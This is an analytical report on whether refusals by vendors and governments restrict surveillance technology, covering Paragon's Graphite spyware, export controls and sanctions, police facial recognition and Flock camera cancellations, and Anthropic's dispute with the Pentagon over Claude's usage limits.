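In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite. Several journalists and activists came forward as targets over the following weeks. The largest scandal was in Italy, a democracy and an American ally.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon* summarises investigators' findings from that June. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, confirmed that the government had used Graphite against two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. A few days later, Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of at least two European journalists, one of them the Italian Ciro Pellegrino. An indicator linked both infections to the same Paragon customer, though the indicator alone doesn't identify that customer.

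Paragon and the Italian government disagree about who ended their contracts. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite against a third journalist, Francesco Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts when Italy declined. Italy's Department of Security Intelligence said it had turned down the offer because it feared for national security and for its standing with foreign intelligence services, but it denied that Paragon had ended the contracts. COPASIR said it had wanted direct access to Paragon's databases instead of the company's help.

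Both sides had reason to slant their accounts. Paragon had an American contract under review at the time and would have wanted to look like a company that drops abusive customers. Italy's agencies would not have wanted to admit that a supplier had dropped them.

Even by its own account, Paragon acted only after WhatsApp had exposed the targeting. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, summarises later reporting by WIRED that Paragon has no technical way to tell whether customers misuse Graphite, or to disable the systems of those that do. The company also says that Graphite stops working within about 12 hours if it doesn't receive essential updates. If both statements are true, Paragon can't switch off a customer's system directly, but it could achieve nearly the same effect by the next day by withholding updates. However, it has almost no way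 of knowing when misuse would justify doing so.

Sandvik is sceptical that cutting off a customer works, because Citizen Lab found that Russia had used a Cellebrite forensics tool on an activist's phone after Cellebrite cancelled the contract. But losing updates should hamper a remote hacking tool such as Graphite more than a forensics tool.

Italy's agencies haven't said what replaced Graphite, if anything did. They could buy a substitute from Memento Labs or RCS Lab, Italian companies that both sell spyware. Ending the contracts hasn't helped investigators much either. After more than a year, Paragon had still not answered requests that Italian magistrates sent through Israel, as Violante reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026). The migrant rescue group Sea-Watch made a new allegation in November 2026, saying that someone had spied on its spokeswoman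 in Italy through spyware on her phone, according to Il Post's *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata* (2026).

### Executive Order 14093 and the ICE contract

President Biden's order of March 2023 defines "commercial spyware" as a complete software suite, sold commercially, that lets its user get into a computer remotely without the owner's consent and copy its contents, record through it or track its location. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the full definition. According to Access Now, a digital rights group, the order forbids federal agencies to use such software only if it poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person, for instance to target Americans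 or enable human rights abuses.

The FBI's decision against Pegasus didn't bind other agencies, and the DEA could still buy Graphite. A presidential order covers the whole executive branch, so a vendor that fails the test loses all its federal customers at once. The order doesn't cover state and local police, foreign governments or private investors.

On 27 September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch for a licence, hardware, maintenance and training. On 8 October, a week after the deal became news, the government stopped the work so that the White House could check whether the contract complied with the order. In December, several outlets reported that AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm, had bought Paragon for $500 million and planned to merge it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company it already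 controlled.

ICE lifted the stop-work order on 30 August 2025, seven months into the Trump administration, as Poulson first reported in *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*. ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. In May, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

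The review delayed ICE by 326 days, leaving Paragon free to carry out the contract on only 154 of the 480 days between signing and closure. But the delay ended without any published finding that Graphite was safe to use, and Access Now warns that the restart doesn't show that anyone completed the review.

The wording of the order was the same in August 2025 as in October 2024, but Paragon's owner and the administration had both changed. Poulson ties the restart of the contract to the sale. American ownership partly answers the objection that the government would be relying on a foreign company for sensitive operations, though Paragon still does its research and development in Israel. The sale did not address the risk of abuse by foreign customers, and the evidence for that risk was much stronger after the Italian findings than when Biden's officials stopped the contract. Neither administration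 explained its decision, so it's hard to say how much the restart was due to the sale and how much to the new administration wanting the tool.

The order also relies heavily on the judgment of the agency that wants to buy the spyware. In a letter of 1 April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic lawmakers that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations, and that he had himself certified that its use complied with the order. The letter came more than two months after the Paragon contract closed. An official in his position has to judge a risk that falls largely on other people, while his own agency benefits.

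ICE may have replaced Paragon with another vendor, or it may have kept access to Graphite through a third party. NPR asked about both possibilities, and the department wouldn't answer. The procurement notice described the software licence as perpetual, but a perpetual licence would be of little use if Graphite really fails within 12 hours of its last update. CBS News's *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reports that Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still demanding an explanation in July 2026. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes the first 77 pages ICE released, out of 673 that were potentially relevant. They were mostly blacked out, but one readable passage mentions enforcing immigration and customs laws, a broader purpose than the one in Lyons's letter.

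Losing ICE as a customer has not visibly hurt Paragon. Paragon and REDLattice had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29%, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026). The whole ICE contract was worth less than 1% of that. The two companies plan to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange around the end of 2026. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that a listing would force the company to disclose more and give shareholders some influence, but that it was a bad sign for anyone trying to curb the spread of spyware. Access Now has already begun lobbying investors. In September 2026 it wrote to four pension funds about their money in AE Industrial, according to *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026).

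### How large the market is

The Atlantic Council has tried to map the companies and people behind the spyware trade. Its report *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) lists 561 entities in 46 countries that were active at some time between 1992 and 2024. The first edition listed 435 in 42 countries.

Both totals include people and companies other than spyware makers. The researchers included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society groups had reported that it sold spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. They then added its investors, suppliers, holding companies, partners and important individuals. Of the 130 entries new to the second edition, 55 are individuals, 34 are investors and only 4 are vendors.

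The dataset is also a poor measure of growth. Only 43 of the 130 new entries began in 2024, and the researchers had missed the others the first time. They also counted older entities as active in 2024 if they found no sign of either activity or dissolution that year. The dataset probably undercounts brokers and resellers, though, whose involvement usually comes to light through leaks, and companies registered in places such as Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, where public registries contain little information.

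The clearest change is the rise in the number of American investors in the sample, from 11 to 31 in a year, more than from any other country. One American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in 2025 even though Candiru is on the Entity List, so being listed evidently doesn't keep American investors out.

### What brokers and resellers do

A vendor's promise to be selective about its customers means little if it sells through intermediaries that aren't. A later *Mythical Beasts* study (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) examined these intermediaries through two expert roundtables, individual interviews and published cases. The interviewees, who included some intermediaries, spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check much of what they said.

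A broker typically buys a single component, such as a software flaw or an exploit, from the researcher who found it and sells it to a government, a spyware vendor or another broker. A reseller obtains the rights to a finished product and may rebrand it, adapt it to local needs or bundle it with training and technical support. Vendors may own their resellers or hire them, and Intellexa has done both.

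Several of the published cases involve sales that trade rules should have prevented:

- In 2017 the Israeli vendor Quadream set up a reseller, InReach, solely to promote its products outside Israel, and used it to bypass the EU's export controls.
- Bangladesh forbids direct trade with Israel. In 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers based in Hungary and Thailand.
- In 2021 Bangladesh bought from Intellexa's reseller Passitora, which had sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands.
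- Ten resellers handled Pegasus sales to Mexican government buyers, with vague contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

To get an export licence, an exporter has to tell the authorities who will use the product and for what. When the first buyer is a trading company in a permissive country, the authorities may consider that buyer acceptable, or may have no say over the resale. Software is also difficult to control because a customer may use it over the internet without receiving a copy. Bromley and Maletta note that countries haven't settled how export controls apply in that case.

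Intermediaries restrict the market somewhat, mainly by raising prices. Industry members at the roundtables said that each broker adds 10–15% to the price of an exploit. Three resales would raise it by 33–52%, enough to put off some smaller agencies but probably not a determined government. In Poland, a reseller charged the anti-corruption bureau nearly $1.5 million on top of NSO's price. Brokers also sometimes sell one exploit to several vendors, so a single patch by Apple or Google can disable several products at once.

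Roberts and colleagues want governments to adopt "Know Your Vendor" rules, which would make brokers and resellers disclose their suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. They also propose better company registries, and a voluntary certificate that would give well-behaved intermediaries faster licensing and a better chance of government contracts. The disclosure rules and the certificate work best on companies that want American or British government business, but a reseller that depends on sales to Bangladesh may never bid for any.

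### What licence denials can show

EU countries require licences to export most spyware outside the Union. Their licensing decisions are among the few public sources on how often governments refuse a sale, and Bromley and Maletta compiled these decisions for 2015 to 2022.

| Year | Licences: phone interception or jamming | Licences: internet surveillance | Licences: intrusion software | Denials, all categories |
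|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | not available |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | not available |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 (applications) | 16 (applications) | 20 (applications) | 37 |

Communications monitoring software and forensics tools have had their own categories since 2021. Together, they accounted for 7 licences in 2021 and 29 applications in 2022. Another 7 applications that year were for other listed items.

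Governments deny applications fairly often. In 2019 they denied 81 and granted 44. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown, they denied 13 applications for intrusion software, the category that includes spyware, and granted 16, a refusal rate of about 45%. The rate for phone interception equipment was 11%.

The figures don't show what the refused customers did next. A government that failed to get Italian spyware in 2017 may have gone without, bought an Israeli product or received the Italian one through a reseller, and the table would show one denial in each case. The number of denials doesn't measure deterrence either, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. The table also counts a large licence the same as a small one.

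The data have other gaps, as only 14 member states reported for 2022. Some of the intrusion software licences may have covered tools for testing a company's own security. The countries reported only two licences or applications for forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU sell them. This may be because many products fall below the technical threshold for control. Licensing also does not guarantee restraint. Bromley and Maletta cite a report that the Greek government admitted licensing Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar.

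### Whether sanctions reduce the trade or move it

Bromley and Maletta write that American export controls and sanctions are "widely credited" with a significant effect on the companies they target. The article they cite is about NSO, whose finances were already poor when the US put it on the Entity List. Sale prices also offer some support. Candiru, which was on the list, sold for $30 million in 2025, while Paragon, which wasn't, had sold for $500 million a few months earlier. The two companies surely differed in other ways, but a buyer would presumably pay less for a blacklisted business. Candiru had also paid a law firm to seek its removal from the list, which suggests that the listing was hurting its business.

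Companies can respond to restrictions by moving. The German vendor FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which goods to control, after the group added intrusion software to its list. Others stayed and complied. One European maker of surveillance systems saw an advantage in export controls because they could bring political and economic support from its own government. Candiru's sale to an American firm may have been another kind of move. The Israeli news outlet Calcalist said the sale was meant to "bypass US sanctions", but Candiru was still on the US Entity List in April 2026.

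Intellexa is the hardest test, because the United States used nearly every measure it had against the group. The Commerce Department put four of the group's companies, in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, on the Entity List in July 2023. In March and September 2024, the Treasury imposed sanctions on people and companies in the group, saying that its Predator spyware had targeted American officials. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future nevertheless found renewed Predator activity in 2025. In December 2025, the Trump administration lifted the sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

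Two months later a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the use of Predator. They face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). The case took almost five years, and Rijtano finds that victims elsewhere in Europe are still waiting for redress. One advantage of a prosecution over a listing is that the defendants can't escape it by renaming the company.

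On this evidence, sanctions can badly damage a named company, but nobody has shown that they reduce the number of governments with spyware. Intellexa's customers could keep using Predator or change supplier. NSO's blacklisting encouraged Paragon to sell only to countries that Washington approved of, which may be the best result sanctions have had. It moved part of the trade to a more selective vendor, but Italy was the kind of customer such a vendor would accept.

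Sanctions would be harder to escape if more governments applied them. The Pall Mall Process, which began in 2024, produced a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. Under the code, states should license hacking tools only for a specific user and a defined lawful purpose, and should impose financial and travel restrictions on those responsible for abuse. Twenty-six states, including the US, had endorsed it by September 2025, and Panagiotopoulos's *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (2026) gives the number as 27 in March 2026. The signatories include Italy, Greece and Hungary. The Atlantic Council found the industry unusually concentrated in Israel, India and Italy, and of those three only Italy was among the first 26 to sign.

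## Police facial recognition and number-plate cameras: vendors and cities that refused

Spyware makers sell mainly to national governments, but American police technology has thousands of buyers, mostly cities and counties that decide on contracts in public. In 2020, three large vendors refused to supply police with facial recognition. Since then, more than 200 local governments have dropped number-plate cameras, nearly all made by one company, Flock Safety.

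### The withdrawals of June 2020

In June 2020, amid nationwide protests against police violence, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a different limit on supplying facial recognition. IBM went furthest, telling Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition to anyone. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition service for a year. According to Computer Weekly, it kept serving groups such as Thorn, which look for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft said that it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed it, and that it had no such customers at the time.

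Amazon made its pause indefinite on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021), the American civil liberties group. Amazon gave no reason. Microsoft has kept its ban on facial recognition for American police. But IBM took a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics platform that matches faces for police and immigration officers.

None of this did much to reduce American police's access to facial recognition. Amazon's Rekognition had few known police users. Detrick (2018) names two early ones, the Orlando police and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Most departments with facial recognition got it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling it, so a department that lost Rekognition could sign with one of them almost immediately.

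American police don't have to report how often they use facial recognition, so no national figure shows whether use fell after June 2020. The scattered evidence suggests it didn't fall much. When the FBI published photos of the people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview, The Markup (2021) reported. They got 13 potential matches, according to AI Business (2021).

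Amazon's refusal may also have been incomplete. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project called Tyr. Rekognition also recognises objects and text, and the FBI may have wanted it for those, so the disclosure doesn't prove that Amazon broke its promise. According to Biometric Update, a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's biometric services to British police. Amazon says it doesn't let police use the face comparison feature.

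### Clearview AI

Clearview built its database by copying photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people pictured. An officer uploads a photo of a face, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Unlike conventional police systems, which search mugshots or driving licence photos, Clearview can identify people who have never been arrested and whose state doesn't share its licence records. Canadian authorities found the practice illegal in 2021 and demanded that the company delete Canadians' data.

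Clearview grew after its larger rivals withdrew. In August 2020, two months after Amazon's announcement, ICE signed a $224,000 contract with the company. By March 2023, Clearview said it had 30 billion photographs and had run nearly a million searches for US police. ICE signed another contract, for $3.75 million, in September 2025. This growth shouldn't be credited to the refusals, though, because Clearview sold access to its own database of photographs, which Amazon never offered. Amazon's Rekognition only compares faces with pictures the customer supplies.

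A lawsuit restricted Clearview more than any competitor's refusal did. The ACLU sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in the May 2022 settlement Clearview agreed never again to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. But Clearview had already said in 2020 that it was dropping its private customers, and the settlement still allowed it to sell to federal agencies and police in the other 49 states.

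### City bans and borrowed searches

Cities began refusing police facial recognition before vendors did. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using the technology (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). By January 2021, The Markup had examined 17 such bans and found police who thought they could still use it.

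Police can get around a city's ban on facial recognition by asking another agency to run the search. In 2024 The Washington Post reviewed police documents from Austin and San Francisco and found that officers in both cities had repeatedly sent suspects' photos to agencies that still had the software. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches after the city's 2020 ban, and some appeared to produce hits, according to the extract on Slashdot. San Francisco's police made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* says those requests went to a regional intelligence centre and to the police in nearby Daly City.

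These cases show that leakage happens, but the numbers are small. The eighteen known searches over four or five years come to about three a year in Austin and one a year in San Francisco. The two police forces, among the country's largest, would surely have run many more with their own software. The true figures could be several times higher, since an officer who phones a friend in the next town may leave no record. Even so, having to ask somebody else probably discourages routine searches, and the bans seem to have prevented most of the use they were aimed at.

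New Orleans is stronger evidence against the bans. A private camera network scanned faces in the street and alerted officers to people on a watch list. Because the network was private, the city never had to buy the capability itself. The programme broke a city law, and the police said they had paused it after the Post revealed it in 2025. Stanley (2026), an analyst at the ACLU, reported in April that emails released to an activist showed it was still running, and in more troubling ways than the Post had first described.

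### How many governments dropped Flock

Flock, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that photograph the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate and records the car's make, model and colour. Police can search the results, including pictures shared by other cities. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies had contracts with Flock in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). The company told Axios that there were over 120,000 cameras by August (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

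Counts of the departures differ because the counters define them differently:

- DeFlock, a campaign group, had about 100 cities in August 2026 that had switched cameras off, rejected a deal or cancelled one.
- Secure Justice, an Oakland group opposed to surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them left in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July, TechSpot reports.
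- The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, had 284 local governments on its list by 22 October. It counts any vendor's contract that a government has cancelled or let lapse since the start of 2025, and leaves out those that only paused or that switched to another vendor.

The last figure is the most useful because it excludes governments that only changed supplier. However, it counts Newburgh, New York, twice, once for September and once for October, and a few entries are for cameras that had not yet been installed. If nearly all of the 284 were Flock customers, they make up between 5% and 6% of the police agencies Flock serves. Thirty of the entries date from the first three weeks of October, so the departures continued after the summer.

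### Why they left

Many residents objected to what outsiders could do with their city's data. Pflugerville, Texas, found that 459 outside agencies had searched its cameras about 1.6 million times in six months (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). A search of many cities at once presumably counts in each of them, so probably few of these searches were about Pflugerville. Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to leave Flock in February 2026 after unauthorised federal access to its data (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). Deputies in Texas had used Flock to help investigate a woman they suspected of travelling for an abortion.

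Police misuse was another common reason for dropping the cameras. Fortune (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, some to track former partners. Other governments mentioned money, including Itasca County, Minnesota, which called its cameras "easy money to cut". Maries County, Missouri, left after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

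Some of the 284 governments counted as refusing the cameras were following state decisions. Florida banned the cameras from land beside state roads, and Panama City and Live Oak cancelled soon afterwards. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding them, and Hewitt and Stephens County also blamed the loss of state money.

The cities also influenced each other. The police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, said that Flock's conduct towards other municipalities had "greatly diminished" his trust in the company. More important for the theory of refusals, the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the tool had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighbouring Henrico County voted to leave Flock the same month.

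Flock's customers buy access to a camera network and also supply part of it, so each refusal makes the product slightly worse for those who remain. When Pflugerville covered its cameras, 459 agencies could no longer see its traffic. By contrast, NSO's other customers lost nothing when the FBI turned down Pegasus. The effect of a Flock customer's refusal is local, because a detective in Richmond cares far more about cars in Henrico County than cars in Arizona. Losing 6% of customers evenly across the country might go unnoticed, but the same number of departures around one city could make that city's contract pointless.

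### Rival vendors, neighbours and cameras that stayed on

Axon, best known for Tasers and body cameras, also sells number-plate readers. It used to work with Flock, but the two fell out in early 2025 and became rivals (Stanley and Yu, *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, 2026). In August 2026, Axon's chief executive told investors that "a significant number of agencies" wanted to convert from their existing readers. Axon wouldn't tell reporters how much business it had gained from cancelled Flock contracts (MPR News, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, 2026).

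Denver, the best-known city to switch vendors, signed a one-year deal with Axon after residents worried that Flock data would reach immigration enforcement. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he was puzzled because Axon works with ICE. Axon holds several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Langley has an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor, but he has a point. A city that leaves one vendor over federal access gains little unless its new contract limits that access better than the old one did. Longmont, another Colorado city, also chose a Flock competitor.

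Other cities also turned down a replacement for Flock. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled Flock and rejected a proposed replacement from Axon. Albany, California, voted against Motorola's readers three days before its Flock contract expired, and Princeton, Texas, dropped both companies' products before installing them. Nobody has published a count of the cities that switched, so the share of lost Flock contracts that went to rivals is unknown. The Institute for Justice's list does show that well over 200 governments had given up plate readers without signing with another vendor at the time it recorded them.

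After a city ends its contract with Flock, other customers' cameras can still record its residents. The city of Newburgh cancelled, but the surrounding town, also called Newburgh, still uses Flock. Lookout News reports that Flock cameras at Home Depot and Lowe's shops within ten miles of Phoenix feed the company's national police network. Seven Arizona governments had ended their contracts by August 2026, but a resident of one of those places who drives to a hardware shop may still end up in the database. Police elsewhere can look up that record, even though police in the resident's city may have lost access to it.

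In several places the cameras kept working after the refusal. Syracuse, New York, revoked Flock's permission to operate on city property and required it to remove its readers by 26 May 2026. The city's police kept using them until 18 June, when officials unplugged them, nine days after the news site Central Current asked whether they were still on. The town of Verona covered its cameras with bags because Flock was slow to take them down, according to emails obtained by 404 Media. Flock said the confusion arose because Verona had let its contract lapse instead of cancelling it. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that police departments elsewhere had also resorted to unplugging or removing cameras themselves.

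A council's refusal doesn't always bind its own police, either. In December 2025, two San Diego council members asked the police to consider other companies, but the police signed a further deal with Flock, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the following April.

### What Flock changed

On 13 August 2026 Flock announced its largest set of changes so far. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, lists them:

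- The default period for keeping plate records falls from 30 days to 7, with an option to preserve records for an active case.
- A city can choose which offences other agencies may search its cameras for, and so allow searches for stolen cars while blocking immigration enforcement.
- By the end of the year, every police customer must use a tool that flags abnormal searches, and Flock will lock out the user until an administrator has reviewed the activity.
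- Officers must enter a case code for each search. They can skip this in an emergency, but an administrator will then see the search flagged.

Flock had already offered the last two safeguards as options, case codes from July 2025 and the auditing tool from April 2026. Just over a third of customers had adopted the auditing tool. Langley says the changes reflect "years of work and deliberation", which may be true of the engineering but doesn't explain why Flock made the two safeguards compulsory in the middle of the worst month for cancellations. The cancellations probably had a lot to do with it. So, presumably, did the arrests of officers and the newspaper stories, which would have embarrassed Flock even if no city had left.

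Individual customers had got less by asking for changes. Flagstaff, Arizona, tightened its sharing settings, but residents still objected, and the city eventually ended its contract. Hirschman's point that complaints work better when customers can leave seems to hold for Flock, though the company acted only after many had left.

The new 7-day default for keeping records applies only to new police customers, and existing ones keep their current periods unless they choose otherwise. A camera that keeps records for 7 days holds 77% fewer of them at any moment than one that keeps them for 30. If 370 average agencies switched from 30 days to 7, the network would lose about as many stored records as if 284 average agencies left altogether. The shorter period hinders detectives little, since by Flock's own analysis over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. Its main benefit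 is making it harder to reconstruct where somebody was a month ago.

Offence filters address the complaint about federal access more directly, provided officers enter the true reason for a search. In *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, Marlow (2026) says one of the changes might be an improvement but dismisses several others as repeats of inadequate measures. He writes for the ACLU, which campaigns against Flock's cameras, so no safeguards Flock was likely to adopt would have satisfied him.

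In October, Stanley (2025) reported that Flock's default agreement with police departments gave the company a licence to share their plate data. On 21 August, Flock's chief legal officer, Haley (2026), announced revised terms. He says that Flock has never sold customers' data and that only customers make decisions about sharing it.

### Flock's growth and its losses

Flock was still expanding while it lost these customers. Investors valued it at $8.4 billion in April 2026. In August, Langley said that by the end of the year Flock would have added seven times as many customers as had left. By DeFlock's count of about 100 departures, that would be about 700 new customers. The comparison makes Flock look stronger than it was, because departures rose steeply that same month. It also doesn't measure the size of each customer's system. El Paso's council shut down a system of 150 cameras, and a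 new customer might be a small private community with two.

Flock had around 1,600 employees before voluntary departures in October reduced the number by 18%, according to Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. On 2 December it announced a further cut of 28%. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that a notice filed with Georgia's labour officials gives this cut as 391 of 1,409 jobs. The figures don't quite match, since an 18% drop from 1,600 would leave about 1,310 employees, but they imply that Flock lost between 36% and 41% of its staff in about two months.

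Flock's loss of 5% or 6% of its police customers can't by itself explain cuts that deep. ABC News attributes them to slower growth than the company expected, and Flock hasn't publicly blamed the cancellations. The refusals most likely contributed by discouraging new customers. A company that investors value at $8.4 billion hires for the customers it expects to win, and a council that has read about Pflugerville may decide not to sign, which wouldn't be counted as a cancellation. If this is right, the refusals cost Flock more in future business than in lost contracts, long before it was close to shutting down.

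Flock also sells other products, and drones are its fastest-growing line. Berkeley's police oversight board warned in March that the city's plans would put plate readers, fixed cameras, residents' video feeds and drones on Flock's platform alone (Berkeley PAB, 2026). Agreeing to such a package would make it much harder for a city to cancel the plate readers later.

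## Military customers that changed supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon, Microsoft and Unit 8200

Armed forces have more money and more sellers to choose from than a city that drops Flock's cameras, and their governments may be able to punish a supplier that refuses them. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Five months later, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every legal purpose.

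### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the defence software company Palantir hosted it, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

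The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it still banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were purely contractual. Another party hosted Claude, and once Anthropic had delivered a version, it couldn't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

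Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. A promise to obey the law couldn't meet the surveillance objection, because Anthropic was worried about what the law allows.

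In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it didn't, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 26 February he publicly rejected the demand, writing that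 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Replacement within hours

The government did much more than change supplier:

- On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.
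- Late that evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two different laws. The next morning one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here".
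- Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
- On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use".

Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies signed the May agreements. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* names the same companies without Oracle. Eight is probably right, because DefenseScoop cites the Pentagon's press release for its count.

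Either number overstates how many substitutes Claude had. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or computing, and Reflection makes open-weight models. Claude's closest rivals came from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had all held Pentagon contracts since the previous July (SpaceX through xAI). It's also unclear how many of the eight could start straight away. The Pentagon didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether all of them were already authorised for classified work.

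The Pentagon was more likely than the refused customer in the earlier eight-supplier example to find a willing seller, because it had signed up Claude's main rivals before it gave Anthropic a deadline.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The day after the deal, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

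| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use allowed within Anthropic's usage policy | Use allowed for "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
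| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only deployment, filters run by OpenAI, security-cleared OpenAI staff |

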